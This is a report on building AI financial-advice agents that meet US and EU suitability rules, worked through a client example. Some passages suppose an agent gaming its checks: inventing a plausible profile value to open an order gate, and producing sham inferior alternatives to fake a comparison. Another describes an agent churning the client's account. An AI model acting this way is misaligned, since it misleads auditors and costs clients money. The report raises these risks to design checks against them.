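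A workable profile therefore stores more than values. Suppose Ana first spoke to her agent on 1 December 2026, after linking her bank account. Part of her profile might look like this:

| Fact | Value | Source | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | Ana's message | 1 December 2026 | Stated |
| Savings | $40,000 | Ana's message | 1 December 2026 | Stated |
| Monthly spending | $3,000 | Average of 12 months' bank transactions | 2 December 2026 | Inferred; Ana confirmed it |
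| Roof | $15,000, due June 2028 | Ana's message | 1 December 2026 | Stated |
| Investment experience | None | Ana's message | 1 December 2026 | Stated |
| Attitude to risk | "Fine with high risk" | Ana's message | 1 December 2026 | Stated; conflicts with the roof |
| Income | Empty | None | None | Not yet asked |
| Debts | Empty | None | None | Not yet asked |

No regulator prescribes this layout, but it makes several duties easy to audit. An auditor can trace each value to its source message or document and check whether the source supports it. The dates show which facts are out of date, and the status column separates what Ana said from what the software worked out.

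Inferences need the separate mark because they are often plausible but wrong. A regular deposit of $2,600 might be Ana's salary, or it might be her sister's half of the mortgage. The agent should show her the inference and its basis ("I see $2,600 arriving each month from the same sender; is that your pay?") and should not trade on it until she confirms it. If it asks her to confirm 20 inferences at once, she will probably press "yes" without reading, so it should ask separately about the few that could change what it does. An auditor can verify that no trade rested on an unconfirmed inference, but will find it much harder to establish whether Ana paid attention when she confirmed one.

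Information that a client refuses to give is different from information that is merely missing. FINRA does not allow a broker to make assumptions about a factor that the customer declines to provide. If Ana won't disclose her income and the agent calculates it from her deposits, the agent is arguably doing more than assuming, since it has evidence, but it is still overriding her refusal. It is safer for the agent to record "declined" and leave the income field empty.

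### Wording the questions

In February 2017, SEC staff issued guidance on robo-advisers (reprinted in Morgan Lewis, 2017), which then managed about $83 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance*. Robo-advisers had limited contact with their clients and relied heavily on online questionnaires. The staff suggested that firms consider whether the answers give them enough information to conclude that their advice is suitable, whether the questions are clear or come with explanations and examples, and whether they have taken steps to deal with inconsistent answers (Lowenstein Sandler, 2017). To address inconsistencies, the staff recommended design features such as a pop-up box that alerts the client when a new answer conflicts with an earlier one.

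A conversational agent can improve on a pop-up by explaining a term in several ways and asking a follow-up question. But Article 54 requires a firm to take reasonable steps to ensure that clients are likely to understand its questions and that its profiling tools are fit for purpose, and this is easier to check with a questionnaire, which gives every client the same wording. A compliance officer can review one form in an afternoon, but can't review every version of a question that the model rephrases for each client. The deployer could fix the wording of the most important questions and let the model explain them. It could also log each question as the client saw it, so that an auditor can sample the variations.

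European guidance expects firms to counterbalance clients' assessments of themselves, according to A&L Goodbody's *ESMA Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), a law firm's summary. A person who knows little about investing is poorly placed to judge how much she knows. So instead of asking Ana whether she understands diversification, an agent should describe two portfolios and ask which would lose more if one company failed. It should ask about her savings, spending and commitments, which are a better guide to whether she can afford losses than her own opinion. An auditor can count how many of an agent's questions have checkable answers like these.

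Firms must also explain clearly and simply that they assess suitability in order to act in the client's best interest, and they may not discourage a client from providing the information. Under the second rule, a "skip" button in the interface is probably acceptable, but one labelled "most people don't need this" probably isn't.

### "High risk" and a bill in 18 months

Ana has told her agent that she is fine with high risk and that she needs $15,000 in 18 months. When a customer selects objectives that appear inconsistent, FINRA expects the firm to clarify what the customer intends and, if necessary, to reconcile the objectives or decide how to handle them. FINRA does not allow the firm to simply choose the answer that permits the sale.

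Some of the conflict comes from how the profile is built. FINRA understands a time horizon as the time a customer expects to invest to reach a particular goal, and Ana has more than one goal. If the profile has only one time-horizon field, entering "18 months" would keep all $40,000 out of the stock market, while entering "until retirement" would put the roof money in it. The agent should instead record each goal separately: $15,000 for the roof by June 2028, $9,000 in reserve that she can reach at any time, and $16,000 to grow over a period she hasn't yet specified.

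The agent then needs to work out which goal Ana's remark about risk applies to. Under FINRA's guidance, risk tolerance combines the ability and the willingness to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. Ana's remark concerns only her willingness, and she can afford to lose almost none of the roof money. The guidance also allows customers to keep different profiles for different accounts, but a firm may not use a factor from one account to justify a recommendation in another. Applied to Ana's goals, that rule means an agent may not use her appetite for growth to justify what it does with the roof money.

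The agent can resolve the contradiction with two questions. The first is about scope: "You'll need $15,000 for the roof in June 2028. Does 'high risk' apply to that money too, or only to what's left?" Most people would answer "only what's left", which resolves the conflict. If Ana says it applies to everything, she either misunderstood or has another way to pay, and the agent should find out which before continuing.

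The second question tests her willingness to take risk. The agent might ask what she would do if her $16,000 dropped to $10,000 in the first year and took five years to recover. Her answer would still be a prediction made while she is calm, but it is more informative than "high risk", and a reviewer can compare it with what she does later.

A deployer can write a rule that triggers these questions. For example, if any goal falls due within five years and the client's stated risk level is above "low", the agent must ask which money the risk level applies to and record the answer before recommending anything. The five-year threshold is a matter of judgement. Such rules catch only the contradictions that someone anticipated. A language model can look for others, such as when a client describes herself as experienced and then asks what a dividend is, but it is unlikely to find them all.

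### When a field is empty

Regulators differ on whether a firm may give advice when it lacks some information about the client. Under Rule 2111, FINRA lets a broker make a recommendation without some factors if it still knows enough about the customer to have a reasonable basis for it. The SEC's staff are stricter about retail investors and say that a firm without sufficient information should generally decline to advise until it has obtained it. Article 54 goes further and prohibits a firm from recommending any investment if it does not obtain the required information.

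In practice the three positions are closer than they look, because each depends on which facts are necessary for the decision in hand. Ana's income shows how much can depend on one field. If she takes home $4,000 a month and spends $3,000, she will save

18 × $1,000 = $18,000

before the roof is due. She could then pay for it from income and leave $31,000 of her savings free for the long term, after the $9,000 reserve. If she takes home $2,800, she will instead draw

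18 × $200 = $3,600

from her savings over the same period, and the free sum falls from $16,000 to $12,400. With the income field empty, an agent can't tell which of these positions she is in. Her marital status would probably matter less to the choice between two index funds, though it could matter a good deal if her husband has savings of his own.

A deployer can enforce the missing-information rule in ordinary code. The component that sends orders and recommendations first checks the client's profile, and sends nothing if a mandatory field is empty, out of date or in unresolved conflict. This check should run outside the language model, because a model instructed to ask about income may still fail to do so after a long conversation. An auditor can test the check in minutes by deleting a field and requesting a recommendation.

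A model can get past the gate by filling the field with any value. If it has to supply a risk level before it can finish its task, it may write "moderate", which is plausible for almost everybody but true of fewer people. The gate would then open even though Ana never supplied that fact. Requiring a source for every entry makes this harder, because the software can reject a value with no message or document behind it. But the software can't easily detect when the model has read too much into a real message, so somebody has to sample the entries and read the conversations.

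The block should also cover only what the duty covers. An agent with an incomplete profile can still explain what an index fund is, keep Ana's money in her savings account and tell her which answers it needs. If she places her own order and the EU's appropriateness test applies, missing answers lead to a warning rather than a refusal, and the firm must record the warning and whether she went ahead. Cash loses value to inflation while she waits, but a month's delay is easier to undo than a purchase that puts the roof at risk.

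### Keeping the profile current

A client's profile can become out of date. Brokers should generally update it before making a recommendation if they know or have reason to believe that the client's circumstances have changed. The SEC's staff give the birth of a child, marriage, divorce and retirement as examples. Under separate record-keeping rules, brokers must also try to update account information periodically. Advisers must generally keep the profile current so that they can adjust their advice. In the EU, a firm with a continuing client relationship needs procedures to keep its information adequate and current. A firm that provides periodic suitability assessments must review its recommendations at least once a year, or more often for riskier clients and products.

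The agent should store Ana's need as a calendar date. If it stores "18 months", the entry will still read "18 months" a year later, when the roof is six months away. Other facts need expiry periods based on how quickly they change. Her date of birth never expires, her spending might need checking once a year, and her pay needs checking whenever the deposits change or stop. The deployer has to choose these periods, and an auditor can then verify that the agent did not act on an expired fact.

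An agent that manages a client's money continuously can look for changes in their circumstances in the bank account, since it has no annual meeting at which these might come up. If the client loses their job, for example, a salary deposit will be missing. The agent should ask the client about the missing deposit before changing their profile, since the employer may only have paid late.

The agent should keep a client's old answers when it records new ones. If Ana lowers her risk tolerance after a bad month, her earlier answer is still needed to explain why the agent bought what it did in the spring.

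### How well advisers, firms and models learn about clients

Human advisers set a fairly low standard for fitting advice to a client's circumstances. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues studied Canadian households that used financial advisers. Client attributes, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial sophistication, explained about 12% of the variation in clients' holdings of risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30%. An adviser's own portfolio also predicted the clients' holdings well.

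The most obvious explanation is that the advisers collected the facts and then recommended what they liked themselves. Another possibility is that the questionnaires measured risk tolerance badly, in which case the recorded answers would explain little even if the advisers followed them faithfully. Either way, a completed profile is weak evidence that anyone tailored the advice, and a deployer should not offer one as proof of suitability.

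Takayanagi, Izumi, Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues (2025) tested language models in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, a laboratory study with 64 participants. The models often matched human advisers at eliciting preferences, but they could struggle when a user's needs conflicted, as Ana's do. When a model misunderstood a participant, its advice had little effect or steered the participant towards unsuitable assets.

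The participants preferred and felt more trust in a model with an extroverted persona, although it gave worse advice. The study is small, and models have improved a great deal since, so they may well compare better with human advisers now. The finding about users is less likely to become outdated. A deployer that uses customer satisfaction to measure how well its agent questions clients could end up rewarding a likeable persona rather than good questioning.

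The largest recent review of how firms collect a single type of client information covered sustainability preferences. In 2024 and 2025, 29 national supervisors jointly examined 245 firms, mostly banks, through desk reviews and on-site inspections. ESMA (2026) published the results on 6 May. Under EU law, a client with sustainability preferences may want a minimum share of environmentally sustainable investments, as defined in the EU's taxonomy; a minimum share of "sustainable investments", as defined more broadly in its disclosure regulation; or products that take account of principal adverse impacts, such as pollution. Many firms had trouble explaining these options to clients, and some dropped the technical terms altogether.

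Several of the faults that the supervisors found would be easy to reproduce in software:

- Some firms asked only about the types of product they had to sell. When firms offered clients a choice of minimum percentages, the options for taxonomy-aligned investments often stayed below 10%. The firms explained that they had designed the ranges to match their current products.
- Some clients expressed a general interest in sustainability without giving details, and certain firms recorded them as having no preference.
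- Clients who expressed no preference should count as neutral and remain eligible for any product. Some firms offered them only products without sustainability features.
- When clients expressed detailed preferences for more than one type of product, some firms looked for investments that met all of them and others settled for any one. Most firms did not systematically tell clients which method they used.
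- Some firms recommended a product that didn't match the client's preferences before the client had agreed to relax them. Others recorded only the final preference and not the reason for the change.

ESMA's review shows that these faults occur but doesn't give the number of firms with each one. ESMA also asked supervisors to favour dialogue over enforcement while the EU revises its sustainable finance rules, except in cases of clear breaches or mis-selling.

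The same faults can affect questions about things other than sustainability. The answer options can determine the answer, so a firm that asks only about the products it sells may record preferences only for those products. An agent's profile needs distinct values for "not asked", "asked, no preference" and "interested, details unclear", because a program that stores all three as an empty field will treat them alike. If Ana accepts a compromise because no fund meets her preference, the agent should generally apply it to that piece of advice only and leave her standing preference unchanged. Under the European Commission's recitals, firms giving advice should establish a client's other objectives, time horizon and circumstances before asking about sustainability, so that the sustainability questions aren't used to sell something unsuitable. A log of the conversation would show whether the agent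 followed that order.

### Asking for less

All the requirements so far lead the agent to collect more information about Ana. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts this through its principle of data minimisation, which allows an organisation to process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. The conflict is limited because the suitability rule in Article 54 also requires only necessary information. A firm has good reason to ask for Ana's income if it needs it to judge whether she can bear a loss, but that doesn't justify asking which clinic she visits.

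FINRA encourages brokers to collect more. It doesn't require them to ask whether there is anything else they should know, but it considers it better practice to gather as much relevant information as possible before making a recommendation. This is harmless advice for a human adviser with an hour and a notepad, but for an agent with access to a client's inbox, it could mean collecting ten years of correspondence, since nearly any of it might be relevant to something.

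The linked bank account is the hardest case. The agent needs only one number from it, Ana's monthly spending of $3,000, but the transactions behind that number can reveal her health, religion and politics. The agent could calculate the average, show it to her, store the confirmed figure with the period it covers, and delete the transactions. An auditor could then no longer recalculate the figure from the agent's own records, but that seems acceptable for a number that Ana has checked and can look up again at her bank. A deployer might keep the transactions if she disputes an inference drawn from them.

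Questions also take up the client's time, and a client who gives up halfway may go to a general-purpose assistant that asks nothing. The agent can limit the burden by asking for facts when an action needs them. It can explain an index fund without knowing anything about the client, but it needs most of the profile to recommend where to put the $16,000. ESMA similarly expects firms not to collect sustainability preferences again when they already have recent and relevant answers, unless they have a material reason to think something has changed.

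Postponing questions also carries a risk, because an agent that doesn't notice when an explanation turns into advice will recommend a fund with half the profile empty. The gate described above reduces this risk for orders, which always pass through code. It does less for a recommendation made in the middle of a chat, where the only safeguard against naming a fund too early in reply to Ana may be the model's own reading of the conversation.

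## Matching an action to the client

Suppose Ana has now filled the gaps in her profile. She takes home $3,000 a month, spends all of it, and has no debts. She doesn't expect to need the $16,000 before she is 68. When the agent asked what she would do if it fell to $10,000, she said she would leave it alone, but that a loss of that size was about as much as she could take. The agent now has enough information about her to recommend something, but it also needs enough information about the products, and it has to pick one that fits her.

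### Understanding the product

Before considering whether a fund suits Ana, a broker must have grounds to believe that it suits at least some investors. FINRA calls this reasonable-basis suitability. Rule 2111 requires the broker to research a product enough to understand its potential risks and rewards. A broker who recommends a product without that understanding breaks the rule, even if the product fits the customer. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest keeps this requirement and also requires the broker to understand the product's costs. Article 54 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565 similarly requires firms to have, and be able to demonstrate, procedures for understanding the features, costs and risks of the products they select.

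The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, which has no legal force of its own, says that a human adviser can't rely solely on the firm's approved list and must personally understand each investment. When an agent gives the advice, there may be no human adviser in the conversation, so a cautious deployer would make a named employee responsible for understanding each product the agent can recommend. This is practical for a menu of 40 funds but not for 40,000 securities, which is a good reason to keep the menu short.

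The deployer must also check that the model explains each product correctly, because a fluent description can still be wrong. The deployer could keep a structured record of each product, using the factors that the SEC's staff list: objectives, initial and ongoing costs, liquidity, likely behaviour in different markets, potential losses and any unusual features. Each entry should cite the prospectus or another current document so that an auditor can compare the two.

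Test calculations are also useful. Take a fund that promises twice an index's daily return. If the index rises 10% one day and falls 9.09% the next, it ends where it began. The fund rises 20% and then falls 18.18%, so $100 becomes

$100 × 1.20 × 0.8182 = $98.18.

The investor has lost almost 2%, although the index ended where it began. A model that predicts the investor will break even is wrong about how the fund works, and the agent shouldn't be able to recommend that fund. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because this well-known example may have appeared many times in the model's training data. Testers should also change the numbers and ask about less familiar products.

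### Fitting the product to the person

Customer-specific suitability, the more familiar half of the duty, is the fit between the recommendation and this customer's profile. FINRA's rule lets the importance of each factor vary with the case, so a broker has to weigh them together. Article 54 divides the judgement into three tests, and a transaction has to pass all of them:

- **Objectives.** The transaction must meet the client's investment objectives, including her risk tolerance and any sustainability preferences.
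- **Ability to bear losses.** The client must be able to bear the investment risks financially, consistently with her objectives.
- **Understanding.** The client must have the experience and knowledge to understand the risks involved.

Separating the tests prevents a strong result on one from offsetting a weak result on another. If the agent proposed a complicated derivative to a wealthy widow, the proposal might fail the third test even though she could afford to lose $16,000.

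The ability to bear losses is the easiest to turn into numbers. A related FINRA rule forbids a broker to recommend a purchase, or a programme of continuing purchases, without a reasonable basis to believe the customer can afford the commitment. An agent might suggest that Ana add $200 a month to her fund, as many savings apps do. Her income equals her spending, so the $200 would have to come out of her reserve or the roof money. A program can catch this by subtracting her spending from her income.

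Understanding is much harder to test. An agent can explain a diversified fund to a first-time investor and then ask her what would happen to her money in a bad year. Her answer gives some evidence of knowledge, though she still has no experience. If she can sell the fund on any working day, a good explanation may well be enough. The more an investment depends on conditions and exceptions, the less an agent should rely on an explanation it has just given.

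### "Suitable", "in the best interest" and "the best available"

Several products can be suitable for the same person without being equally good. If two funds hold the same shares and bonds but one charges almost five times as much, both may fit Ana's objectives and her tolerance for loss. A rule that requires only suitability would let the agent recommend either.

Regulation Best Interest makes it harder to match a recommendation to the customer. Its care obligation requires a broker to weigh the recommendation's risks, rewards and costs against the customer's profile. SEC staff say a broker must always consider cost but can't meet its obligations simply by picking the cheapest option. The SEC itself called considering reasonably available alternatives a key enhancement over the older suitability duty. A recommendation can therefore fail because the broker overlooked a better option.

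The staff cite a 2021 settlement with Rothschild Investment Corp., an investment adviser, that illustrates such a failure. The firm had recommended money market funds that resulted in revenue sharing. Money market funds are among the safest funds, so few clients could have complained that these were too risky. The firm was at fault because it had not considered other funds available to it that had similar strategies, lower costs and higher yields.

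In the EU, the suitability rules themselves require this comparison. Under Article 54, a firm must assess whether equivalent products can meet the client's profile, taking cost and complexity into account. Complexity should be weighed separately from cost. If a plain fund and a structured note could both meet Ana's goal, the note's extra conditions are a disadvantage to her even at the same price.

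None of these rules requires an adviser to recommend the best investment available. According to the SEC's staff, an adviser with access to thousands of investments doesn't have to evaluate every one, only a range wide enough to support a reasonable belief that the recommendation is in the client's best interest. If a firm offers only a few products, even the "most appropriate" one may not be in the client's best interest, and then the firm can't recommend it. An agent whose deployer offers only three expensive funds therefore can't meet the duty just by ranking them correctly.

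### Judging the choice by what was known at the time

The SEC's staff describe the best-interest test as an objective one that depends on the facts of the recommendation and the investor's profile at the time. The test works this way mainly because investment results depend heavily on luck. If regulators judged advice by its outcome, sound recommendations would become breaches whenever the market fell, and firms would protect themselves by keeping clients in cash.

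The same principle means that a good result does not excuse a bad decision. Suppose an agent puts Ana's $15,000 for the roof into shares, and they rise by 20% before the roofer's bill arrives. She has gained $3,000, but the agent had no reasonable basis for risking that money, and a reviewer should treat the case as if she had lost.

"Known at the time" also includes what reasonable diligence would have found. A deployer can't defend a recommendation by showing that the agent never opened the fund's fee table. To judge the recommendation fairly, a reviewer needs the client's profile, the product data and the list of options as they stood when the agent acted, because later versions may make the choice look better or worse than it was.

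### The match as a procedure

A deployer can arrange these duties as a sequence of steps, each of which narrows the options. An auditor can check some steps more fully than others without second-guessing the advice.

| Step | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude products the agent cannot explain | The product record is complete and cites current documents; test calculations come out right | Whether the record captures what is unusual about the product |
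| Apply hard limits from the profile | The amount, the date when the client needs the money, and the loss in a set bad case | How bad the bad case should be; which preferences are really limits |
| Compare the remaining options | The agent logged several options, of more than one type, before choosing; it calculated the total cost of each | Which products are equivalent; whether an extra feature is worth its price |
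| Record why one was chosen | The record predates the order and names the rejected options | Whether the reason is a good one |
| Allow "do nothing" as an answer | The agent can end the task without a trade, and does so in test cases | Whether waiting serves the client better |

The SEC's staff want firms to consider alternatives early, not after someone has already decided. They also say that comparing share classes of one fund is unlikely to be enough. The firm should start with the types of investment that could meet the client's objective and then narrow the field.

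After a language model has selected a fund, it can produce four inferior alternatives and a paragraph on each in seconds, and the result will look like a careful comparison. To prevent this, the deployer can have ordinary code select the candidates and calculate their costs before the model proposes anything. If the model then departs from the resulting order, it must give a reason tied to a fact in the client's profile. An auditor can search for these departures and read the reasons for them first.

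The staff note that no rule requires a firm to document its evaluation of alternatives, but that a firm may struggle to demonstrate compliance without a record. They consider documentation particularly important when a recommendation appears inconsistent with the client's objectives. Keeping this record takes an agent almost no extra work, so a deployer has little excuse for leaving it out.

Developers need to deliberately build in the option to do nothing, because they and users usually judge an agent by whether it finishes the task. If Ana types "invest my savings", an agent built to complete instructions will tend to treat an uninvested balance as a failure. Under Article 54, a firm may not recommend or trade anything if none of its products is suitable, and the SEC's staff interpret the American duties the same way. The deployer should therefore count a justified refusal as a success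 when evaluating the agent.

However, an agent shouldn't use inaction to avoid judging whether an action suits the client. FINRA's rule covers explicit recommendations to hold a security, so advice to do nothing can also need a reasonable basis. Holding cash can also leave the client worse off. If Ana leaves $16,000 for ten years in an account that pays 2% a year while prices rise by 3% a year, she loses about $1,490 in purchasing power.

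### Choosing a fund for Ana's $16,000

Ana's agent may use no more than $16,000. She won't need the money for ten years, and she doesn't want it to fall below $10,000. To apply the $10,000 limit, the deployer has to assume a bad case. US share prices fell by slightly more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, so this example assumes that shares halve and bonds hold their value.

| Option | Bad case for $16,000 | Result |
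|---|---|---|
| Savings account | $16,000 | Kept as the "do nothing" option |
| Fund that doubles an index's daily return | Far below $10,000 | Excluded by the loss limit |
| Ten-year note linked to several companies' shares | Depends on the terms | Excluded because Ana is unlikely to understand its risks |
| Global share fund | $8,000 | Excluded by the loss limit |
| Mixed fund X: 75% shares, 25% bonds, charge 0.20% | $10,000 | Passes |
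| Mixed fund Y: the same holdings, charge 0.95% | $10,000 | Passes |

The bad case depends on assumptions that someone chose, so it is less precise than it looks. Assuming that bonds hold their value is generous, since they fell along with shares in 2022. But if the assumed fall in shares were smaller, the global share fund would pass. An agent that treated $10,000 as an exact limit would also be reading too much into Ana's remark about an event she has never experienced. A human adviser might reasonably recommend 60% or 80% in shares, and no rule determines the right percentage.

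The doubled fund also fails because it is a leveraged product and Ana has no short-term trading objective. The SEC's staff say leveraged products need heightened scrutiny, and that complex or risky products may not be in a client's best interest unless she has an identified objective of that kind. An agent that took "high risk" literally might well have started with this fund.

Savings accounts and mixed funds do different jobs, so the agent has to weigh the prospect of growth against the risk of a fall. Ana wants growth, has ten years and could bear the loss, which favours a mixed fund. The choice between X and Y is simpler. Since they hold the same investments, the difference in the first year is roughly

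$16,000 × (0.95% − 0.20%) = $120.

The gap widens as the money grows. If the investments earn 5% a year before charges, the approximate values after ten years are

Fund X: $16,000 × 1.048¹⁰ ≈ $25,570

Fund Y: $16,000 × 1.0405¹⁰ ≈ $23,800

Ana would have about $1,770 less in fund Y, the more expensive fund. Even if the investments earned nothing for ten years, she would have about $1,140 less. Most savers wouldn't notice a $120 annual charge, because the manager deducts it from the fund instead of sending a bill.

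Fund Y could still be the right choice if it offered something Ana needed, such as sustainability features she had asked for. If the holdings and service are identical, the extra charge is hard to justify. A program can apply this as a rule by choosing the cheapest of the equivalent products unless a recorded fact about the client supports another. Deciding which products are equivalent still takes judgement, because two funds with the same name and benchmark may lend out their shares on different terms, and two with different names may be nearly identical.

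The comparison should count every cost Ana bears, including transaction charges, taxes, exit costs and the agent's own fee. An agent subscription of $10 a month comes to $120 a year, which would cancel the whole first-year saving from choosing fund X. SEC staff make a similar point about accounts, saying that a client who plans to buy once and hold may do better to pay a single commission than a continuing advisory fee.

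### Switching from one investment to another

Suppose instead that Ana had already put the $16,000 into fund Y before she began using the agent. Fund X is still cheaper, but switching to it may have its own costs. When a firm recommends or carries out a switch, Article 54 requires it to collect information about both investments and analyse the costs and benefits of switching. The firm must be reasonably able to demonstrate that the benefits are greater than the costs.

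If fund Y charges 1% on exit, leaving costs Ana $160. Switching saves her about $120 a year, so she recovers that cost in about 16 months. Over her ten-year horizon, the switch is clearly worthwhile, but if she needed the money next summer, she should stay. If selling made a large gain taxable now, the break-even point could move out by years, although she might owe some of that tax later anyway.

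A deployer can program most of this test, and an auditor can recalculate the result. The test is weakest when a benefit isn't expressed in money. "Better diversification" may be a sound reason to switch, but an agent could use it to justify almost any trade. The agent should therefore have to specify the improvement, for example by showing that Ana's largest holding would fall from 30% of her portfolio to 4%. Regulation Best Interest has no separate switching test, but its general duty to consider costs covers exit charges and taxes. A series of switches can do harm even if each one passes the test, so a different check is needed for the series.

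### The European best-interest test that did not pass

Article 54 requires a firm to take cost into account but doesn't expressly require it to choose the cheaper of two equivalent products. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the Retail Investment Strategy would have come closer, by having advisers recommend the most cost-efficient products among those that were suitable and had similar features. Much of the later argument was about what "cost-efficient" meant, and the committee responsible for the proposal adopted clarifications of the term in March 2024, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*.

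Accounts differ on what remained in the rules after the negotiations. According to ABBL's *EU reaches political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy* (2025), a statement by Luxembourg's bankers' association, the December 2025 deal removed the new best-interest test and would instead confirm, in a recital, firms' existing duty to act honestly, fairly and professionally in clients' best interests. But in a June 2026 summary of the final rules, Linklaters described a requirement to recommend the most cost-efficient product unless the firm could show that a more expensive one might provide "objectively greater benefits" to the particular client.

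Linklaters' summary is probably the better guide, since ABBL published its statement 11 days after the deal, before the text was final. Both could be right if the drafters dropped the separate test and put a cost requirement elsewhere. If Linklaters is right, the agreed text would mainly have changed the burden of proof. An adviser can now defend fund Y by showing that it compared the two funds and had a reasonable basis for its choice, though it would struggle to explain the extra 0.75%. Under the agreed text, it would have had to show what Ana got for the extra cost.

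None of this is law as of December 2026. The Parliament voted down the directive in November, and its opponents had conflicting reasons. René Repasi, leader of the German Social Democrats in the Parliament, objected that the text would overload consumers with information and lacked the ban on commissions the European Commission had once proposed, according to a dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Markus Ferber, a Bavarian conservative, objected to new layers of regulation. In its *Open letter to MEPs on RIS*, the fund managers' association EFAMA had urged members to reject the text, arguing that it added complexity and legal uncertainty. BETTER FINANCE, an investors' organisation, thought even the weakened deal was better than the existing rules, according to Mulder.

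Opponents wanted changes in both directions, so a revised text could be stricter or looser on cost. It would also take time to take effect, since most of the rejected changes would have applied only 30 months after publication, around the second quarter of 2029. The Parliament did adopt a separate regulation on key information documents, which, according to Renew Europe, adds a "Product at a glance" section in simpler terms. That should give agents a better source for explaining products, but it doesn't change the standard for choosing them.

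A deployer can adopt the cost rule without waiting for the EU to do so. "Recommend the cheapest equivalent product or record a benefit specific to this client" is a clearer software requirement than anything now in Article 54, and an agent that follows it would also more easily satisfy the existing American and European duties.

### How well language models choose

*Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tests part of this judgement by putting 9,500 investment questions, covering five objectives, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1-70B. GPT-4o was the most accurate on objectives that concern risk alone, such as minimising a portfolio's variance or its maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak to a later low).

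The models had more difficulty with the Sharpe ratio, which measures return in relation to risk:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − risk-free return) ÷ volatility.

If cash pays 2%, a portfolio with an expected return of 7% and volatility of 15% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.33. One with an expected return of 5% and volatility of 6% has a ratio of 0.50, so its expected return above cash is higher for each unit of risk, although its total expected return is lower. To find the best mix of several assets, a model also has to account for how their returns move together.

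These results have limited relevance to a deployed agent because much stronger models have replaced all three, and an agent can hand the arithmetic to an optimisation program that does it exactly. But the program optimises for whatever objective it receives, so the agent still has to choose one that fits the client. The portfolio with the lowest variance might suit money for a roof, but it would probably be too conservative for Ana's ten-year savings. The benchmark has correct answers because each question specifies an objective, which a client like Ana rarely does.

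*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) comes closer to addressing fit. The researchers repeatedly gave a standard risk questionnaire to versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama to see what kind of investor each model resembled when it had no client to represent. All three generally resembled long-term investors. Gemini's answers were moderate and highly consistent, Llama's were more conservative, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and varied the most. When the researchers assigned a persona with a particular age, wealth or level of experience, every model adjusted its answers, but some adjusted more than others.

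The adjustment is encouraging, because a model that gave everyone the same answers would be useless for this work. But neither experiment scored a recommended portfolio against a client's full circumstances, including any large bill due on a known date. A model can become more cautious when told that a client is 58 and still invest the money she needs for her roof.

The default profiles are similar to the behaviour of the Canadian advisers whose clients' portfolios resembled the advisers' own. A human adviser who favours shares affects perhaps a few hundred households, whereas a popular model with the same preference could affect millions of portfolios. If a deployer replaces the model behind its agent, the agent may also recommend a different portfolio for Ana, even though nothing about her has changed.

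## Checking a series of actions over time

Suppose Ana's agent moves her $16,000 from one mixed fund to another about every six weeks. Each switch has a plausible reason and costs her about $160. After eight switches in a year, she has paid about $1,280 and owns much the same mixture of shares and bonds as when she started.

A series of purchases can also change a client's risk. If the agent buys Ana eight funds at $2,000 each, no single purchase looks large. But if each fund has 30% of its money in the same three technology companies, Ana has $4,800 in those companies. Human advisers make both mistakes too, but software makes these mistakes faster. Mills warns that an autonomous agent might make thousands of small decisions, and that the harm may happen before the consumer notices.

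### Quantitative suitability

American rules address this through quantitative suitability. Under FINRA's Rule 2111, a broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended transactions, taken together, is not excessive for the customer, even if each one is suitable on its own. For households, Regulation Best Interest imposes the same duty and adds that the series must be in the customer's best interest.

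The quantitative suitability duty grew out of cases about churning, in which a broker trades a customer's account heavily to earn commissions. Churning is a form of fraud, so a regulator has to prove a guilty state of mind. Quantitative suitability does not require that proof, which makes it easier to apply when software chose the trades. IRI (2022), a trade association for the US retirement-income industry, describes the standard under Regulation Best Interest as negligence.

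FINRA's version once applied only to brokers who controlled the customer's account, either formally or because the customer routinely followed advice she could not evaluate. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) proposed dropping the control requirement, partly because it in effect made customers admit they lacked sophistication. The SEC left control out of Regulation Best Interest, which applied from 30 June 2020, and FINRA's change took effect the same day. So if Ana taps "approve" on 40 trades that a broker's agent suggested, the broker can't defend the series by saying she controlled the account.

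The duty still covers only recommended trades, though FINRA counts trades that a broker makes at its own discretion as implicitly recommended. The deployer should therefore record who initiated each trade and calculate every measure twice, once for the recommended trades that the duty covers and once for all trades, to show what is happening to the customer's money.

A series can also span several firms. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest*, a recommendation must comply with the rule even if the customer carries it out in a self-directed account at another firm. If Ana's agent uses three brokers, each may see a third of the trading, and only the agent's log contains all of it.

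### Turnover and the cost-to-equity ratio

Two ratios help to show whether trading is excessive. Turnover measures how many times a year the agent buys the equivalent of the whole account, and the cost-to-equity ratio measures what the trading costs:

Turnover = annualised purchases ÷ average account equity

Cost-to-equity ratio = annual trading cost ÷ average account equity

Equity is the value of the account minus any loans. The second ratio is also the return the client needs just to break even.

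For turnover, the cases that FINRA cites use a slightly different denominator, the customer's average net investment, measured at each month's end and excluding loans. After a loss, this gives a lower turnover than using average equity. If Ana invested $16,000, her equity averaged $10,000 and the agent bought $64,000 of securities in a year, turnover is 4 based on the money she invested but 6.4 based on her equity. An auditor should check which denominator a deployer uses.

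A turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading. *Broker Dealer Update Overview of Regulation Best Interest and Care Obligations* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm Thompson Hine, applies the same levels to Regulation Best Interest but says only that they "may indicate" a problem. Neither level is a fixed limit, and under Rule 2111 no single test defines excessive activity.

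In the cases that FINRA collected, whether trading was excessive depended heavily on the customer. For customers with conservative objectives, a turnover of 2.10 has supported a finding of excessive trading, and so has a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7%. Cost-to-equity ratios above 12% generally count as strong evidence. But in 1989 a disciplinary panel accepted a turnover of 9.6 because the customers had highly speculative objectives and could afford to lose the money.

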